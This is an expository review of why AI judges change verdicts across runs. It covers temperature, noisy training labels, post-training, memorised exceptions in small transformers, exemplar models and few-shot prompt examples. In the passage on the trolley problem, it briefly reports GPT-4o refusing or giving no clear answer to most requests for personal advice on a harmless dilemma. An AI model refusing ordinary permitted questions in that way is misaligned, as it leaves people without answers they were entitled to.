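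Real models come close to matching frequencies in at least one respect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each maths or trivia question at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. A model is well calibrated if, on questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models (those without post-training), including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

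Their explanation extends the argument about loss. If the answers a model gives 70% probability were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by giving them less probability, and training should make such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The tests support frequency matching in general, but they don't show that noisy labels caused any particular spread in answers. Each test question has one right answer, so the spread mostly reflects what the models hadn't learned.

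### From a spread to a changed verdict

If a judge returns one of two verdicts with probability p, two independent runs agree when both return that verdict or both return the other:

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Temperature changes p before the judge samples a verdict. With two possible verdicts, dividing their scores by the temperature T changes p to p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)). The table shows the chance that two runs agree on a question with a 90–10 spread and on one with a 60–40 spread.

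| Temperature | 90–10 spread | 60–40 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1, apart from numerical effects | 1, apart from numerical effects |

Researchers normally use one temperature for the whole test, so temperature alone can't explain why a judge changes its verdict more on some questions than on others. At any shared temperature above zero, the difference must come from how the judge's probability is split between the verdicts. To make the 60–40 question as steady as the 90–10 question is at a temperature of 1, researchers would have to lower the temperature to about 0.18 for that question only.

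Halving the temperature cuts disagreement between runs from 18% to about 2% on the 90–10 question, but only from 48% to 43% on the 60–40 question. At low temperatures, the verdicts that still change should therefore be mostly on questions where the judge is closest to evenly split. This fits the finding that most changed verdicts come from a minority of questions.

### Reasoning adds earlier draws

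Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, and each word of it is another random draw. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty about an answer before the model starts reasoning from the uncertainty that remains after it has written a particular chain of reasoning. The two are linked by a sum over every explanation the judge might write:

P(verdict) = Σ P(explanation) × P(verdict given that explanation)

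Suppose 60% of a judge's explanations of the tea story focus on the man second-guessing his girlfriend and lead to "wrong" with 99% probability. The other 40% focus on his concern for her health and lead to "not wrong" with 99% probability. Anyone who looks at a single run will see a verdict with a probability of 99%, but over many runs the judge says "wrong" about 60% of the time, and two runs agree only 52% of the time.

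Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the points where such paths divide. They took an answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had the model write new continuations from each token in turn. On one question about an actress, the continuations mostly led to the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which nearly all led to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks were at words that matter to the argument, such as a date, but others were at punctuation marks. By the end of a response, the preceding text had almost completely determined the final answer.

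AI judges show the same narrowing. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked judges to score answers with and without writing an explanation first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The judge wrote only one explanation per judgment, without random sampling, so the 0.039 figure leaves out variation between explanations and doesn't show that explaining makes the judge more self-consistent.

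Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole chains of reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, the most common answer from base models that reasoned was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the alternatives, so these models were less consistent than their accuracy would suggest. The probability of a late token is also a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the gap between token confidence and accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

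If a judge explains itself before giving a verdict, lowering the temperature can change its most common verdict or make it less consistent. Suppose it has three possible opening words. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to "wrong", and the other two have 30% each and always lead to "not wrong". At a temperature of 1, the judge says "not wrong" 60% of the time. At zero, it always picks the most likely opening, so it always says "wrong", which was its minority verdict at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it says "not wrong" about 53% of the time, so two runs agree slightly less often than at a temperature of 1.

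### Post-training can sharpen or distort the spread

The judges people use have had more training after learning to predict text, and some of it has a different goal. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. It earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and the labels still split 60–40. If the model says "wrong" with probability q, its average reward is:

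reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the same noisy labels that led to a 60–40 spread under cross-entropy can now train a judge to give the same verdict every time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version of this method, with a penalty of strength β, the best new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(reward difference ÷ β). With β = 0.1, a 60–40 spread with 60–40 labels becomes about 92–8, and two runs agree 85% of the time. A 90–10 spread with 90–10 labels becomes almost completely one-sided. The noisier question still produces more changed verdicts, but far fewer than before.

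Calibration measurements suggest that post-training does narrow a model's spread of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one further trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the third version's training included a stage that doesn't reward matching answer frequencies.

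However, imitating examples can harm calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that several open models became significantly worse calibrated after learning to follow instructions, probably because such training usually shows one answer per prompt, so the model never sees the alternatives. The remedy they study, label smoothing, moves a little of the target probability to other tokens. If the target for a token is 95% instead of 100%, the loss is lowest when the model assigns it 95%. Label smoothing helped preserve calibration, but it was much less effective in some settings.

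The 2026 review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* concludes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback damage calibration even when accuracy improves. It also points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which favours guessing.

Judges seem reluctant to withhold a verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", but they declared the claim supported or refuted in 21% to 48% of cases. A panel of three judges refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a qualification about patients with lung disease. Xu mentions the incentive to guess as a possible cause but does not test it.

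Post-training can also move a model's distribution of answers away from the human one. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compares Llama-2-7B's answers to opinion questions with people's. On its distance measure, where lower is closer, the base model scored 0.173 and the chat version 0.308. The chat version did worse than giving every option equal probability, which would have scored 0.178.

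A model's answers may also come to vary across rewordings of a question instead of across repeats of the same prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that question wording accounted for a consistently larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. A chat model can look steady when researchers repeat one prompt but still change its answer when they paraphrase it.

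A model that puts most of its probability on one answer will usually repeat that answer, even when it is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of a set of errors by post-trained models persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples was hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong, partly because answers selected for such high probability rarely vary.

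*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how one-sided a model's answers can be without selecting for confidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 questions ten times each. It was right every time on 48.2% of them and wrong every time on 36.5%, so only about 15% produced a mixture. (Ten wrong answers need not be the same wrong answer.)

Developers can also train directly for agreement. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that favours agreement among a model's correct answers and disagreement among its incorrect ones. A judge trained this way could be very consistent on a question largely regardless of how noisy its original training text was.

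### Experiments that vary the labels

The most direct way to test the effect of noisy training targets is to change only the targets. Several studies have done this and measured accuracy, answer spread or stated confidence, but none reports whether noisier targets made a model repeat its own verdict less often.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing the derivation. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that appeared once with a correct solution and again with one, two or four random errors. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. The table shows results for an 86-million-parameter model. The last column is calculated by assuming that the remaining probability is divided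 equally among the wrong solutions in the training data.

| Wrong solutions per problem | Correct share if the model matched frequencies | Measured correct share | Chance that two samples would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% | 35% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 23% |

With more noise, the model gave the correct solution less probability, as the derivation predicts, but still more than its frequency in the training answers warranted. Krestnikov measured the spread without sampling repeated answers. The number of different wrong solutions also rose with the noise, which alone would lower agreement.

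Systematic errors had a different effect. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, and each problem appeared once with the correct solution and once with the wrong one, the models gave the correct solution about 49% of the probability, which is almost exactly how often it appeared. If the same holds for judges, annotators' occasional mistakes would partly cancel out, but judges would still learn a shared habit, such as preferring longer answers, as a competing rule. The result may not carry over to judges, because these models are tiny by current standards and maths problems have right answers.

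Noisy training labels can make a model's answers vary more without much harming its accuracy. Suppose the right answer to a two-way question is obvious, but 20% of the training labels are flipped. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 100%. A judge at temperature zero would still answer correctly every time, but two runs at a temperature of 1 would agree only 68% of the time.

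Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a similar pattern in a decision model. They replaced some of its training labels with random wrong ones and tested it on clean labels. Replacing 10% made no detectable difference to accuracy, replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 percentage points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. The model was overconfident without the replaced labels, but its average confidence fell below its accuracy in every run with them. The "decision flips" they report compare separately trained models and don't measure self-consistency.

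*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed 20% to 40% of the labels on reviews and measured the models' accuracy. With 40% reversed, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, and a small Qwen2 model's fell from 94% to 58%. The study also examined the models' internal activity, but not the spread of their answers.

### Training on the split itself

Other researchers keep the annotators' disagreement in the training target instead of replacing it with the majority label. If annotators split 60–30–10 over three options, the loss is then lowest when the model reproduces that split, rather than at 100–0–0 as with the majority label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, 2025) compared the two methods on three datasets covering images, politeness and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained small classifiers on top of existing models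 without changing the models themselves.

Training on the splits brought the classifiers' spreads closer to the annotators' on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 32%, but their table implies about 20%, with 32% on the images alone. The classifiers' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely. On the sentence task, which had 100 annotators per item, the correlation between the classifiers' entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Each classifier returns its probabilities in a single step, so sampling from them would produce more changed verdicts on the disputed items. This last point is calculated; Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and spread but didn't test sampling.

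Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, got a less favourable result with 28 emotion labels. For three standard methods, models trained on the annotators' splits matched the annotators' spread slightly less closely than models trained on majority labels. For all four methods they tried, uncertainty across emotions followed annotator disagreement more closely with majority labels. One possible reason is that, with only three to five annotators, similar comments still get different majority labels, and a classifier can learn a spread from those.

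Language models can also learn how people's answers are divided. In the survey study, the version of Llama-2-7B trained on each question's most popular answer predicted the spread of opinion worst, and the version trained on the full distribution of answers predicted it best. The chat version's distance from public opinion also fell from 0.308 to 0.109 after training on distributions, so post-training hadn't permanently removed its ability to produce a spread. *Learning to vary* (2025) trained GPT-2 on several human guesses at the next word of each text, and found that about 16 guesses per text gave nearly all the benefit of 40.

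A model can also learn to report disagreement without varying its verdict. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the majority label and state a confidence that matched the share of annotators who chose it. They measured task performance and stated confidence, which provide little evidence about self-consistency.

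The clearest evidence that noise widens the spread of a language model's answers comes from prompts. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in the prompt and gave a controlled share of them the wrong label. The entropy of the model's answer rose with the share of wrong labels for all five models on all five tasks, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.77. Among the three Llama 2 models, the largest had the strongest correlation on every task. Correlations were mostly weaker for a measure that groups a model's outputs by meaning, which is closer to counting repeated answers. However, the experiment changed the prompts, not the models' training. A judge might respond to conflicting examples in its prompt even if post-training had removed most of the spread it learned from conflicting examples earlier in training.

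## Do language models combine general rules with memorised examples?

Small neural networks trained on partly mislabelled data can learn a general rule and also memorise the wrong labels. Larger language models show signs of doing both, but the evidence is less direct. None of it shows that memorised examples make an AI judge change its verdict when asked the same question again.

Noisy labels keep a model's probabilities split between verdicts only if the model can't distinguish the noisy cases from one another. If the tea story appears in the training data ten times with verdicts that split 6–4, even a model with a perfect memory minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to that split. But if the story appears only once, and an annotator labelled it "wrong" by mistake, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "wrong" approaches 1. A model with enough capacity can therefore memorise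 the mistake and repeat it every time.

Real quarrels fall in between, because each story is unique but resembles many others. A model could learn that verdicts on stories of this kind split 60–40, which would make its sampled verdicts vary on old and new stories alike. Or it could use the details of each story to memorise the verdict, which would make it consistent on stories it had seen. Its verdicts on new stories would then depend on what else it had learned.

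Errors also stop being noise once something in the question predicts them. In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied only how the wrong solution to each maths problem in the training data was chosen. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the right solution about 55% of the probability when the choice was unpredictable, but about 43% when they could learn the pattern.

### Learning to add from wrong sums

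*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of memorised wrong labels. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on two tasks. The first was addition, with 40,000 four-digit sums. In 5% of them, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit, so that 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The second task required combining two facts. For example, the model read that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers gave 5% of the 6,400 training questions a random wrong name as the answer.

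The addition model learned the rule first. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although their correct answers were never in its training data. After about 5,000 steps, it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new sums. The two-fact model went through the same stages, though it began to memorise before it had got all the mislabelled questions right. Results were similar when 2% or 10% of the sums had wrong answers.

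After the model memorised a wrong answer, the correct one could often still be recovered from the network's intermediate layers. A transformer processes its input in layers, and researchers can check which answer it would give if it stopped early. At the third of the addition model's four layers, this method recovered the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In the two-fact model, a probe at the sixth of eight layers identified the correct name for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by guessing.

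Du and colleagues also traced which connections inside the network mattered for each kind of answer. The connections behind correct answers to new questions largely overlapped with those behind memorised answers, and were often a subset of them. To test whether memorisation depended on the reasoning, they erased the intermediate result, which in this example is Drew, the person the model needs to identify to work out that the answer is Helen. Erasing Drew made the model less likely to give a memorised wrong name, even though it could have memorised that name for the whole question without identifying Drew. The effect was smaller than for new questions, but still substantial.

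The researchers considered whether the model had built a lookup table, with each question as the key to a stored answer. If so, disrupting any part of the key should make retrieval fail. They tested this by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Disabling the heads that carried the thousands digits badly damaged answers to new sums but did less harm to memorised ones. Disabling the heads that carried the hundreds digits harmed memorised answers about as much as disabling the thousands-digit heads had, but did little harm to new sums, where the hundreds digits affect the first digit of the answer only through a carry. Recall of memorised answers therefore seemed to depend on the whole input, including parts that hardly matter to the rule.

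The model stored an exception by changing how individual neurons responded to a particular addition problem. One neuron responded strongly when the total was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the model memorised this error, the neuron's activity for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its broader pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the neurons' earlier activity removed most of the memorised answers and left the rule intact.

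These results are good evidence against an exact lookup table, but not against exemplar memory as psychologists describe it, in which losing one cue should only weaken retrieval.

Random sampling might make such a model change its answer. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the model completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. So if sampling picked the correct first digit, the model would probably continue with the rule's answer instead of the memorised one. They did not sample repeated answers, and their accuracy figures cover only the most probable digit, so we don't know how often this would happen.

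### When most of the labels are wrong

Du and colleagues deliberately kept the noise low, and accept that enough of it would ruin the model's answers to new questions. Liu and Lu (2026) tested much heavier noise in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. Their networks learned addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones.

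At 80% noise, memorised errors badly damaged the networks' answers to new sums. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, the network answered new sums almost perfectly. It had learned the rule, but the memorised errors were interfering with its answers. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the errors were spread over 112 wrong answers, so the right answer was 28 times as common as any particular wrong one (0.2 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 112) = 28). In a dispute with two possible verdicts, 40% noise leaves the right verdict only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

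Small networks that couldn't memorise the wrong labels often gave the true answer even to mislabelled sums, but with lower probability. Larger networks fitted all the labels and were more confident on new sums. The same noisy data can therefore make a model more or less confident, depending on how much it can memorise.

Networks do not always learn general rules before they memorise examples. Liu and Lu's networks also learned the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones at the start of training, the opposite of what Du and colleagues found. Liu and Lu attribute this to updating the network on the whole dataset at once, which can give mislabelled examples more influence.

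Neither study provides much direct evidence about AI judges. Du and colleagues' main models had only four or eight layers. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter network from scratch on the same sums, and again found the correct answer in early layers and the memorised one in later layers. Even that network is tiny by current standards. Addition has an exact rule, so anyone can tell a memorised error from a correct answer, but the tea story has no such rule. Neither study measured how often a model would repeat its answer.

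### How this compares with people

The addition model has both a rule and memories, like a person in the human mixture model, and both are active for the same question, but it doesn't average the two. For 3012 + 2473, the rule gives 5485 and the memorised answer is 7143. A person who gave the memorised answer a weight of 40% would say about 6148, whereas the model outputs 7143.

Another difference is that remembered outcomes influence people's judgments of new cases that resemble the old ones, whereas the addition model's 2,000 wrong sums had almost no effect on its answers to new sums. In *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021) argue that when people see a training case again, they either recall its exact value or judge it as if it were new. The addition model's memorised answers are closer to this kind of recall. Labels memorised in this way would make an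 AI judge wrong about particular training cases, probably consistently, without affecting its verdicts on new ones. Liu and Lu's noisiest networks match the human model better, because their memorised errors worsened their answers to new questions.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer formal match. In one of its tasks, a transformer predicted the next colour in a sequence of balls drawn from an urn. A memorising predictor considers only the urns in the training data, while a generalising predictor allows for any mixture of colours. Suppose training included only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the current sequence has six red balls and four blue. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 90% red urn, so it gives red a probability of 89%. The generalising predictor stays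 close to the observed 60% and gives red 58%.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that they could predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly with a weighted average:

prediction = w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction

The weight w depended on the training data, and models trained on more urns relied more on the general solution. With a moderate number of urns, models often started with the general solution and moved towards memorisation as training continued.

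The formula looks like the human one, but it averages probabilities instead of numerical estimates, which can make a model less self-consistent. Averaging two estimates gives the same number every time, but averaging a high probability with a low one can give a result near 50%, so the verdict varies between runs. Suppose memory gives "narrator at fault" a probability of 95% and the rule gives it 5%. If the model sampled from either alone at a temperature of 1, two runs would match about 90% of the time. With w = 0.4, the combined probability is 41%, and two runs would match only 52% of the time.

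Nobody has shown that AI judges work this way, though it could explain why they waver on some questions. The transformers in this task remembered whole urns, not individual draws, so a judge that worked this way might remember types of dispute rather than particular stories.

### Rules and remembered words in larger models

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested for exemplars in a model trained on ordinary text by studying how it turns adjectives into nouns. The model was GPT-J, an older one whose training text is public. Some adjective endings follow a near-perfect rule, such as "-ish", which takes "-ness", as in "selfishness". Others vary, such as "-ive", which gives "sensitivity" but "manipulativeness". The researchers fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar model to GPT-J's training text,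 then compared their predictions with GPT-J's choices for 200 invented adjectives.

The rule-based and exemplar models did equally well on the regular endings, where they made the same predictions. On adjectives ending in "-ous", the exemplar model matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule-based model matched 65.7%. On those ending in "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule-based model chose "-ity", which most real adjectives ending in "-lative" take. GPT-J chose "-ness", apparently because "manipulativeness" is so common in its training text.

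Word frequency provides stronger evidence than these small margins. A rule should apply equally to rare and common words, but GPT-J was more confident about common ones, even with regular endings. Its confidence also tended to be lower for endings whose nouns varied more in the training text. This resembles Brehmer's effect, since sampled answers should vary more when the gap between two forms' probabilities is smaller. However, Hofmann and colleagues measured only the probabilities and didn't sample answers.

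People seem to learn from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J is influenced by how often each word occurs. On the "-ive" adjectives, GPT-J agreed with the majority of 22 English speakers 63% of the time, while the newer GPT-4 did so only 44% of the time. If language models make moral judgments in a similar way, one famous case repeated on thousands of web pages could outweigh many obscure ones.

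Everyday reasoning also depends on more than general rules. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios. Both groups did well when soup was on a stove and someone turned the stove on. When the soup was on a table instead, both often failed to infer that it would get colder. The researchers found some neurons in the models that responded to a scenario's structure and others that responded to its content. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons moved the models' answers further from people's than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones did.

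A model can be sensitive to content without using memorised examples. For instance, it can associate stoves with heat without recalling any particular story about soup. Sensitivity to content also doesn't imply that answers are random. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw questions again, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two occasions.

### Famous dilemmas

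Language models' training data presumably includes many discussions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. If models have memorised a standard answer, naming the problem might produce a different verdict from describing it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested each version with 100 requests. GPT-4o's answer was yes 14% of the time when the prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and 100% of the time when the prompt described the situation.

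Memorisation is probably not the reason. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies to the named version, and the rest were split about equally between yes and no. When Himmelreich changed only the question, asking whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time, so the request for personal advice seems to have triggered the refusals. The model's behaviour also changed over time. Nine days earlier, the same version had said yes to the same prompt in 30% of 1,000 requests, a difference too large to be chance.

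GPT-4o-mini's responses are a better hint of a memorised answer. The model answered "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". A general bias towards "yes" would not explain this, because the model nearly always answered "no" when asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It may have learned to associate "yes" with the trolley problem, or it may have failed to account for the reversal.

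Consistent answers don't show whether a model is recalling an answer or applying a rule. The reasoning model o3-mini said yes to all four versions of the trolley problem 100% of the time, which could reflect a memorised answer or a firm principle about saving more lives. A better test would change a detail so that the famous answer no longer fits. Du and colleagues cite research showing that small changes to a question can easily disrupt memorised answers, and suggest that the model then gives the answer it has worked out instead.

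### Examples in a judge's prompt

Developers often include a few past cases and their verdicts in an AI judge's prompt, and the model may generalise from these differently than from its training data. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers trained on synthetic data applied rules when generalising from their training, but relied almost entirely on similarity when generalising from examples in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text made more use of rules when generalising from the prompt, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

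Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how such examples affect a judge. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether 200 answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They ran the judge without random sampling and changed only the four examples in its prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers.

| Examples marked acceptable | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
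|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (one set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

A judge that averaged the verdicts in its examples should become stricter with mostly negative examples and more lenient with mostly positive ones. This judge became more lenient but not stricter. Ahmad and colleagues think it was already biased towards accepting, so positive examples added to the bias while negative ones had to overcome it. They did not record the probabilities needed to check this. There was also only one set with three positive examples, and it had a different mix of question types.

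The choice of examples matters even when they are balanced. Wrong acceptances fell from 40 to 33 between the two balanced sets, and wrong rejections fell from 42 to 36. At least 13 of the 200 verdicts therefore changed, although the overall acceptance rate hardly moved.

Examples that stay the same across runs can bias a judge without making its verdicts less consistent. But some software might select new examples at random for each run. The judge would then be like a person who recalls a different past case each time, and its verdicts could change even at temperature zero.

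A judge's training can also limit the influence of its prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges that decided whether users' requests were safe. Explaining recent slang and events improved their accuracy, and the judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with unfamiliar words. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because the judges that changed most when given relevant explanations also changed most when given irrelevant ones.

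The judges responded much less to new definitions of safety. On requests in four languages, two revised definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They could evidently apply much of the new definitions, but they tended to use the standard they had learned in training when the question mentioned safety.

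## Which explanation fits the evidence better?

The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations better than either one alone. Training shapes the probability a judge gives each possible verdict, and sampling from those probabilities makes the verdict change from run to run. Memorised examples can affect the probabilities, but they can't by themselves make a judge change its verdict.

### The case for each explanation

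The memory explanation starts from the finding that a network can learn a rule and then store exceptions to it, as Du and colleagues' addition model did. A judge trained on noisy targets may have stored many cases whose verdicts conflict with its rule or with each other. A new story that resembles several of these cases could then push the judge toward conflicting verdicts.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately gave language models conflicting memories. They continued training four existing models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of these people, a second biography named a different university or employer. The researchers then took the people for whom a model gave the second version, and amplified the attention heads that most favoured the first. The model switched its answer for 84% to 99%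 of them, so it had evidently kept both versions. The same intervention worked 48% to 78% of the time with facts about real people and events.

According to the sampling explanation, verdicts vary because the judge draws each one at random from a range of possible answers, which requires no stored cases. The best evidence for this explanation is that flip rates fell when Yagubyan lowered the temperature. If memory alone caused the flips, there would be no reason to expect this drop, because temperature doesn't change what the model has memorised.

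### Why neither is enough alone

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Without randomness, it therefore reaches the same verdict on the same input, whatever it has memorised. A person may reach different verdicts on the same input because they may recall different past cases each time. *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (Giguère and Love, 2013) describes this view of how people predict uncertain outcomes, such as the winner of a baseball game.

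Pham and colleagues tested models with conflicting memories at temperature zero, which removes sampling. Each model gave the second version of the fact for about half of the 1,000 people. Its choice varied from person to person, but it should name the same university every time it is asked about the same person.

Memory can therefore explain why a judge gives different verdicts on two similar stories, or on two wordings of the same story. Different verdicts on identical requests also require a source of randomness, such as sampling, rounding differences or software that picks new examples for the prompt each time.

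Temperature supplies the randomness in verdicts but doesn't explain why some questions produce more flips than others. Yagubyan's two judges ran at the same temperature, yet their flip rates depended on the subject. On coding questions, GPT-4o-mini had a mean flip rate of 39% and GPT-4.1-mini 22%. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o-mini had the lower rate, 11% against 32%. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%. These figures are rough because there were only a few questions of each type.

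### Training shapes the spread and sampling exposes it

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a mathematical version of the combined explanation. They consider a model that learns from k experts, each equally likely to label any given example. With unlimited data, a model that minimises cross-entropy learns the experts' average:

model's probability of a verdict = (1 ÷ k) × Σ (probability that expert i gives that verdict)

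Suppose six of ten annotators always blame the narrator of the tea story and the other four never do. At a temperature of 1, a judge trained on their verdicts contradicts itself, even though none of the annotators do. At a temperature close to zero, it always gives the majority's verdict.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models to predict moves from games between people below a chosen skill rating. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Players make different mistakes, so any one mistake gets little of the model's probability, and a low temperature nearly eliminates it. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diverse training data. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small share of positions,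 much as most changed verdicts come from a minority of questions. (In chess, the majority's move is often a good one. The majority's verdict on a moral dispute has no such guarantee.)

In this explanation, memorised cases help shape the spread. Pham and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL trained on the conflicting biographies with a copy trained on only one biography per person. The two looked alike until the last eight of their 48 layers, where the entropy of the next token kept falling towards zero in the model without conflicts and rose towards 1 in the other. The study's other three models showed the same pattern.

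### Checking the predictions

The table compares the three explanations. "Memory alone" assumes no randomness, and "sampling alone" assumes training doesn't give some questions a wider spread than others.

| Test | Memory alone | Sampling alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature | No effect (contradicted) | Fewer changed verdicts (mostly supported) | Fewer changes, and the rest mostly on near-ties (mostly supported) |
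| Repeat an identical question | No changes (contradicted) | Changes at a similar rate on every question (contradicted) | Changes mostly where the spread is wide (supported) |
| Reword the question | Verdict can change even at temperature zero (supported) | No more changes than on identical reruns (contradicted for most judges) | Extra changes, mostly where the spread is wide (supported) |
| Ask about a case close to a memorised one | Small edits change more answers near mislabelled cases (supported for image classifiers, untested for AI judges) | No effect (contradicted for image classifiers, untested for AI judges) | As for memory alone, but with steady reruns on the memorised case itself (untested) |
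| Train on noisier targets | More changes between similar cases (supported for image classifiers, untested for AI judges) | No effect on the spread (contradicted for small models) | A wider spread (supported for small models) and so more changed reruns (untested) |

Lau found that lowering the temperature made little difference to two Claude models' scores, which is the main exception to the other findings on temperature. Rounding differences may matter more for those models, or the service may handle the temperature setting differently.

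Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the most evidence on rewording. Rewriting Reddit stories from another point of view, while keeping the facts the same, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5%. They regard the 7.5% as ordinary inconsistency, because 8.3% of unedited stories did not get the same verdict all three times.

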